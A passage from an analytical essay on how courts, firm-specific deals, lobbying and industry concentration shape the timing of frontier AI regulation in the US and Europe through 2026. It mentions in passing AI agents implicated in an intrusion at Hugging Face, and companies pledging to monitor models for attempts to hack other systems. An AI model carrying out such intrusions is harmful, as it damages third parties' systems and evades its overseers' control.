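| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | August 2024 | Final approval of settlement, July 2026 | Payment; destruction of pirated files; no limit on training with purchased books |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | Most claims survived dismissal; settlement agreed January 2026 | Undisclosed settlement terms |
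| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | November 2024 | Judgment for GEMA, November 2025; OpenAI appealing | Damages; ban on reproducing the lyrics, which may limit the release of some models |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025 | Coordinated with similar suits; no reported verdict | None ordered so far |
| *Florida v. OpenAI* | June 2026 | Request for an injunction pending in November | None so far; could limit training |
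| Eight states' suits against OpenAI | October 2026 | Early stage | None so far; could limit self-improving models |
| Nonprofits' suit against five developers | November 2026 | Early stage | None so far; could stop development |

Courts were not much faster than legislatures, even though they didn't need a new statute. The Munich judgment came 35 months after ChatGPT's release, three months after the EU's first duties on model developers and two months before SB 53 took effect. The judgment in *Bartz* came almost 44 months after the release, less than two weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine model developers. Italy's data protection authority moved much faster under existing privacy law. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the service went offline in Italy for about a month. Unlike a court, the authority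 could start an investigation without waiting for someone to bring a claim.

### Why would the powerful accept strong courts?

Powerful people sometimes strengthen courts, even though one might expect companies and officeholders with enough influence to delay a statute to weaken the courts too. Two theories explain why powerful people do this, but both concern constitutional courts, which can strike down laws.

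Tom Ginsburg's *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) treats a strong court as insurance. Politicians who write a constitution don't know whether they will win the next election. If they lose, a court can protect them from the winners. Suppose a strong court would cost a party 10 units of influence while it governs and save it 15 while it is in opposition. If p is the party's chance of governing, it should want the court when

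15 × (1 − p) > 10 × p,

which means when p is below 60%. Ginsburg compared South Korea, Taiwan and Mongolia. South Korea's constitution of 1987 came out of bargaining between rivals who could each lose the presidency, and it created a powerful court. In Taiwan a dominant party expected to stay in office, and the court gained power more slowly.

Ran Hirschl was more suspicious of the politicians' motives in *Towards Juristocracy* (2004), a study of Canada, Israel, New Zealand and South Africa. He argued that when elections began to threaten the position of established elites, the elites gave judges more power because they expected judges to share their views and protect their policies from new majorities. He called this hegemonic preservation. Business leaders who wanted secure property rights supported the elites, as did judges who wanted more influence.

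Both theories apply best to cases in which companies challenge AI laws. In December 2025 Musk's company xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets and forced it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Trump also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. If Hirschl is right, companies will probably bring more such challenges as they lose ground in legislatures. Ginsburg's theory also suggests that Republicans in Congress will value the courts more after losing both houses in November.

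Neither theory explains much about *Bartz* or *Raine*. Nobody created copyright or negligence courts with AI in mind, and the developers didn't choose to be defendants. Legislators can also overturn an ordinary copyright or product liability ruling by passing a statute, while a constitutional ruling is much harder to reverse. A developer that fears lawsuits from users therefore has reason to ask elected politicians for protection from judges, which is the reverse of what Hirschl's elites did.

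But developers also rely on courts to enforce their contracts and protect their trade secrets, so they would lose a lot if courts became weak in general. It makes more sense for them to seek a narrow exemption from certain claims.

### How much politics a lawsuit needs

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit, without any legislature voting to make it pay. The European Commission can fine a developer at most 3% of its worldwide turnover, so it could impose a fine that large only on a developer with a turnover of at least $50 billion. Such a large payment by a rich company counts against a simple version of the elite-interest account. It also complicates Glaeser and Shleifer's argument that large companies can defeat lawsuits, although Anthropic might have fought on if the potential damages had been smaller.

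The pattern of results is consistent with Stigler's theory, though. Publishers and songwriters, who are organised and have money at stake, obtained results before most of the bereaved families did. But the publishers' and songwriters' injuries are also easier to prove, so organisation may not be the main reason.

Suits by states depend more directly on politics, because voters in most states elect the attorney general. Florida asked for its injunction five weeks before the November election, and the eight states sued less than three weeks before it. The office of attorney general was on the ballot in Florida and six of those eight states. The attention account can explain these filing dates well, but not when judges will rule. Filing a complaint is also easy, like introducing a bill, so the number of suits is weak evidence that courts will restrict frontier development.

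Developers can avoid a public ruling through arbitration as well as settlement. Many companies' terms of service send users' disputes to a private arbitrator, whose decision usually sets no precedent. But Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft failed to force ChatGPT users into arbitration over its cloud-computing deal with OpenAI, though it did get their antitrust claim dismissed. Arbitration clauses also do little against people who never agreed to them, such as authors whose books a company copied, or against a state enforcing its own law.

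A legislature can end lawsuits against an industry. In the late 1990s American cities began suing gun makers over the costs of violence, and in 2005 Congress passed a law requiring courts to dismiss most such cases, including pending ones. Tobacco companies had less success in Congress. States began suing them in 1994, and by 1998 the companies had agreed with 46 states to pay about $206 billion and restrict their advertising. The lawsuits constrained the industry 11 years before Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco in 2009, but only because Congress had let them continue.

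## What changes when only a few firms build frontier AI?

American states could settle with the tobacco industry in 1998 partly because four companies sold nearly all the country's cigarettes. Frontier AI is similarly concentrated. If Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that the United States has only five to ten frontier developers, their chief executives could all meet in one room, as several did at the White House in September 2026. This concentration could delay binding rules, because a few companies can easily organise against them, or bring them forward, because a government can easily find and watch a few companies.

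### Why a few companies can fight a rule more easily

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often do little about it, because each gets the benefit whether or not they help. Suppose blocking a rule would be worth $1 billion to an industry, and the campaign to block it would cost $100 million. If the industry has five equal firms, each would gain $200 million, so any one could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $100 million ahead. If the industry has 100 equal firms, each would gain only $10 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone. They would have to collect contributions, and each would be tempted to let the others pay.

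A firm will pay for the campaign by itself if

s × V > C,

where s is its share of the benefit, V is the value of blocking the rule to the whole industry, and C is the cost of the campaign. Here s must be above 10%, so an industry of up to nine equal firms could fight the rule without any cooperation. One large firm can have the same effect in a crowded industry. If it would receive 30% of the benefit, it would pay for the campaign and the other 99 firms would get their share for nothing.

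Five firms may still fail to act, because each would rather one of the others paid. The example also assumes that they all want to block the rule. Suppose the fifth firm expects to gain $150 million from the rule, perhaps because it already complies and its rivals don't. It would then spend up to $150 million to get the rule passed, which is more than the cost of the original campaign to block it. Olson's argument suggests that the leading AI developers will be politically active, but it implies delay only if they all oppose the rule.

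### Why a few companies are also easier to regulate

Supervision costs less when there are fewer developers, but a government still has to fund it. An agency that spends $5 million a year supervising each developer would need $25 million for five developers and $500 million for 100. Even the smaller sum exceeds the $15 million operating budget that Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed US AI Safety Institute. The article also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the center needs $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan.

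Blame is also easier to assign when only a few companies could be responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion five days after Hugging Face reported it. If hundreds of developers had been testing equally capable agents, investigators might have needed much longer to work out whose agents were involved.

A rule that covers only a handful of companies creates few opponents. Legislators can set a compute or revenue threshold that leaves out almost every other business, as California did with SB 53, and so avoid a fight with thousands of employers. A company that disagrees with the rest of the industry is also more useful to legislators when there are few developers. If one of five says it can accept a rule, the other four will struggle to argue that nobody could, whereas legislators may treat one of 100 as an exception.

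### Personal privileges and impersonal rules

A government that faces only a few companies may not need a general rule. *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), by Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast, examines a much larger version of this problem. It argues that for most of recorded history, powerful groups kept the peace by sharing out privileges, such as monopolies, land and the right to form organisations. These privileges were personal because they depended on who someone was, whereas an impersonal rule treats everyone in the same category alike.

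The history of American corporations shows the difference. In the early nineteenth century, a business that wanted to become a corporation usually needed its own act of the state legislature, a requirement that favoured people with political friends. Especially from the 1840s, states increasingly let anyone incorporate who met the same published requirements.

North, Wallis and Weingast set out three conditions a society must meet before it can extend impersonal rules to most people. One is the rule of law for elites, which means powerful people can rely on settled rules and courts when they deal with each other. The others are organisations that outlive their members and political control of the military. In their account, elites get impersonal rules first, and other people may get them later.

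One can infer from this that a government facing a few AI developers will bargain with each of them and postpone a general law, though North, Wallis and Weingast did not draw this inference. Their theory is only a loose guide to one industry, because it is about whole societies over centuries and the United States has long had courts and general laws.

When only a few firms build frontier AI, officials could plausibly put off a general law and rely on firm-specific deals, which are arrangements between a government and one or a few named companies. Suppose negotiating over one model takes officials 10 weeks of work and getting a law passed takes 300. If five developers each release two major models a year, the negotiations take 100 weeks of work a year, and a law would take three years to save as much work as it required. With 50 such developers, it would take less than four months. Officials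 who bargain with each company can also reward the helpful ones and threaten the others, and they would lose some of that power under a law that treated all companies alike.

Companies may eventually want a law to protect them from this treatment. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist, recounts North and Weingast's work on England. Before 1688 the Crown often broke or changed the terms of its loans, so lenders were wary and credit was expensive. Afterwards it needed Parliament's consent to change the terms. A developer that can't predict whether officials will block its next model is in a similar position. Firm-specific deals could therefore delay a law at first and later give companies a reason to ask for one.

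### Vetting one model at a time

The US government began to vet individual models in June 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for officials to examine frontier models before release. *The Captured Exception*, an essay by Harmonious Discourse that is critical of the government, says the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. On 12 June, the commerce secretary sent Anthropic the export control directive on Mythos and Fable.

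The essay describes the directive as a one-page letter that gave no reason for the restriction. The directive required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use the models, including its own foreign employees in California. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide three days after releasing them. The directive was binding only on Anthropic, and the essay points out that competitors with comparable models could carry on.

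OpenAI then negotiated with several agencies before it released GPT-5.6 widely. No statute required it to wait, and the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process productive, while the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer told Axios there was "far too much confusion" about the vetting.

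The administration had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. In September a coalition was still asking it to publish the document so that Congress could use it to draft a law (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). When officials keep their standards private, a company has to rely on its relationship with them, which is much closer to a personal privilege than to an impersonal rule.

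Urgency could also explain why the government acted against one company. The essay gives weight to John Locke's argument that legislators can't foresee every emergency, so officials sometimes need to act without a rule, as when someone pulls down a house to stop a fire from spreading. If officials believed that Mythos was an immediate danger, they might have sent the same letter even if the industry had 50 developers. The Commerce Department had already used such letters against chip companies.

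The lack of a general rule may have led to the directive. Officials and companies had no agreed way to judge the severity of a "jailbreak", a method of getting around a model's safeguards. A source told Axios that a common standard might have made the export controls unnecessary. The reporting duty that Trump revoked in 2025 had covered tests of these safeguards. So the events of June show that a government can manage a few companies one by one, but they don't show that it had no law because it could do so.

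### What six companies signed

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Others attended the meeting but didn't sign, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon both develop models, so the accord didn't cover every large American developer.

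The signatories promised four layers of checks, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes. Each company would monitor its models during training and deployment, including for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team would make sure the monitoring worked, an outside auditor or evaluator would assess it, and an independent committee of the board would oversee all of this.

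The page-long Accord leaves most of the difficult choices to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both keep their promises while testing for different dangers with different degrees of care.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no court can enforce it as law. A company that broke its promise might still be sued if it had misled customers about its safety checks, but the binding rule would then be the older consumer law against deception.

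On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and three other senior officials. It met the accord's signatories on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

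Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is one of the task force's leaders. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that his agency had sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for information about safety incidents and privacy. Two of the companies are therefore discussing voluntary promises with an official whose agency is investigating them. There is no public evidence that he has offered to go easier on a company that cooperates, but the overlap shows that a government can have other powers over the companies it negotiates with.

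### Do such deals replace a law or prepare for one?

The Accord's signatories wrote that turning their commitments into law might make sense "over time". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reads this as declining to support legislation immediately. The Accord also helps opponents of a law, because a senator who doesn't want to vote for compulsory audits can now say that the companies have already agreed to audits.

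But a voluntary promise can also make a law cheaper to accept. Suppose an audit system costs a developer $30 million to set up and $5 million a year to run. A law requiring audits would then cost the developer $35 million in the first year. If the developer had already set up the system voluntarily and intended to keep it, the law would cost it almost nothing extra and would make its competitors pay too. Crowell & Moring point out that the FRONTIER Act contains many of the Accord's elements, so Congress already has a bill that could make the promises binding.

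President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023, and in October he signed an order requiring developers to report to the government. California later turned the companies' voluntary safety frameworks into a legal duty. Both cases are consistent with the idea that voluntary promises help bring about binding rules. But growing concern about AI could have led first to the promises and then to the rules, even if the promises themselves made no difference. Biden's commitments never led to a statute from Congress, and the next president revoked the reporting requirement.

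The task force could soon provide better evidence. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to examine the risks and recommend what role the federal government should have in regulation. Its report is due around the start of February 2027, counting from Trump's announcement. If the task force treats the companies' compliance as a reason not to legislate, the Accord will have worked as a substitute for law, but if it proposes making the four layers compulsory, the Accord will look more like a first draft of a law.

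It's hard to show that the deals have delayed binding rules so far, because Trump opposed such rules before he made the deals. He may have chosen the Accord because he didn't want a law. The Accord didn't stop Lori Trahan from strengthening her bill in November.

Experience in other countries suggests that a small number of companies doesn't by itself lead a government to prefer deals. The EU faced the same leading developers but passed a general law. No single European official could have offered them what an American president can, since EU legislation needs the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council. Britain, where ministers can bargain more freely, has relied on voluntary testing and has no law on frontier developers. China reviews many chatbots individually but does so under published measures, which shows that a government can make case-by-case decisions within a general rule.

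### Do the companies act as one bloc?

Several developers have asked for federal rules, but their proposals differ. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the plans that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI had each published by July 2026. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and a single American system to replace separate state ones.

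They disagreed about who should have the final say. Amodei proposed a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block models from the day the agency opened. Hassabis preferred something like FINRA, the body that American stockbrokers fund to police themselves under federal supervision. The new body's reviews would be voluntary at first and could become compulsory later. Altman looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and wanted an American-led forum that would certify countries as well as companies.

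All three companies call for regulation, but their plans would make rules binding at very different times. Under Amodei's plan, the agency would have the power to stop a release as soon as it opened. Under Hassabis's, a respected standards body could exist for years before any company had a legal duty to obey it. Altman's forum would have to persuade other governments to join, which could take even longer.

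The plans appeared within about five weeks, during which the government restricted Anthropic's models and delayed OpenAI's. This timing fits the idea that unpredictable treatment makes companies want general rules. But Altman had previewed his plan in April, before either intervention. All three executives also cited threats to national security, so they may have been responding to what the models could do.

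OpenAI went further on 9 September, when its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the situation required "more than voluntary commitments" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned in December, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. He asked for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and compulsory incident reports. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* calls this a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation. OpenAI signed the voluntary Accord on 29 September.

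The statement committed OpenAI to little at the federal level. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that it named no federal bill. OpenAI did endorse four California bills, but one of them, SB 813, doesn't itself require developers to hire an auditor. OpenAI wanted the federal duties to apply only to the few companies able to build the most powerful models, and it opposed using them to restrict models that the public can download. Critics close to the White House accused the companies of trying to raise costs for smaller competitors, but that charge is less convincing because OpenAI did not ask for rules that covered those competitors.

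Antitrust law gives the companies another reason to involve the government. Five developers might be able to agree privately to test their models for longer, which 100 could not do, but competitors who agree to slow down risk a lawsuit. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to "pace" AI development, and the regular meetings planned under the Accord could raise similar concerns. Infobae reports that OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection for competitors that share information. A law that required the same tests of everyone would reduce the need for a private agreement.

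### Where the money went

Federal lobbying on AI reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026). The large technology companies still spend more than the specialist developers. In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Anthropic's total had nearly tripled and OpenAI's had nearly doubled. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

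Lobbying totals can mislead. A watchdog group put the third-quarter spending of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, but the figures in the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae explains that Nvidia uses a different accounting method from the other two. More importantly, Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that listing a subject in a lobbying report doesn't show whether a company supported or opposed a particular clause, and that spending money doesn't show that the company got the result it wanted.

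Campaign spending shows the division much more clearly, because the industry's money went to two rival networks of super PACs. The table's spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
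| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Spending in the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

An independent tracker found only $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The networks' totals may include state races and other costs. By any of these counts, the networks spent far more on the campaigns than the roughly $9 million that Anthropic and OpenAI together reported for their own federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. Public First alone spent over ten times Anthropic's share of that lobbying total.

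About 85% of Leading the Future's candidates won, compared with 59% of Public First's, but these rates are weak evidence of the groups' influence because Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. It had less success in competitive races. Groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

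Leading the Future's best-known victory had mixed results too. The network spent more than $8 million in a New York congressional primary against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but Stan notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The attack mobilised safety advocates, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor and then supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed.

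The industry did not act as if it had one shared interest. OpenAI's president funded one network and Anthropic funded its rival, so much of the spending on each side offset the other's. Olson's theory can explain why both sides had donors willing to pay so much, but it also has to account for investors such as Andreessen and Horowitz, who don't run a frontier developer but have stakes in many technology companies.

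Equal spending doesn't give the two sides equal chances, however, because a determined opponent can stop or weaken a bill more easily than its supporters can pass it, as NDTV Profit points out. A divided industry can therefore still delay a federal law if the side that wants delay has enough allied lawmakers.

### What rivalry does to information about harm

Competition among developers affects how they lobby and what a government can learn from them. Callander and Li found that more competition makes it harder for policymakers to learn what companies know about the harm their products may do.

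An invented example shows one way this could happen. Suppose a developer discovers a danger in its new model, and the government will delay the release by six months if the developer reports it. The delay would cost the developer $100 million if it has no close competitors, because its customers would wait, but $600 million if it has several, because many customers would leave. Hiding the danger would cost it $300 million on average in fines, lawsuits and lost trust. The developer would therefore report the danger if it had no close competitors but hide it if it had several.

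A general rule could change that choice. If the government delayed every model with the same danger, fewer customers could switch to a competitor, and the cost of reporting might fall to $200 million. The developer would then be better off telling the truth. When officials restrict only one company, as they did in June, they give its rivals a reason to keep quiet. This goes beyond Callander and Li's finding, but it suggests that firm-specific measures could make a government slower to discover that it needs a law.

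Competition can be strong even with few firms. Five developers that release similar models every few months may compete harder than 50 companies that each serve a separate market. If some of the five merged, officials might find it easier to learn what the companies know, but the remaining firms would have a larger stake in blocking any rule, which would make Callander's race harder for the government to win.

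Companies can also reveal each other's problems. According to Axios, Amazon had flagged a weakness of the kind that led to the export controls on Anthropic. Amazon develops its own models but is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it had reasons both to report the weakness and to keep quiet about it. A company with no stake in its competitor would have more reason to exaggerate a weakness, because a false alarm could keep the competitor's model off the market.
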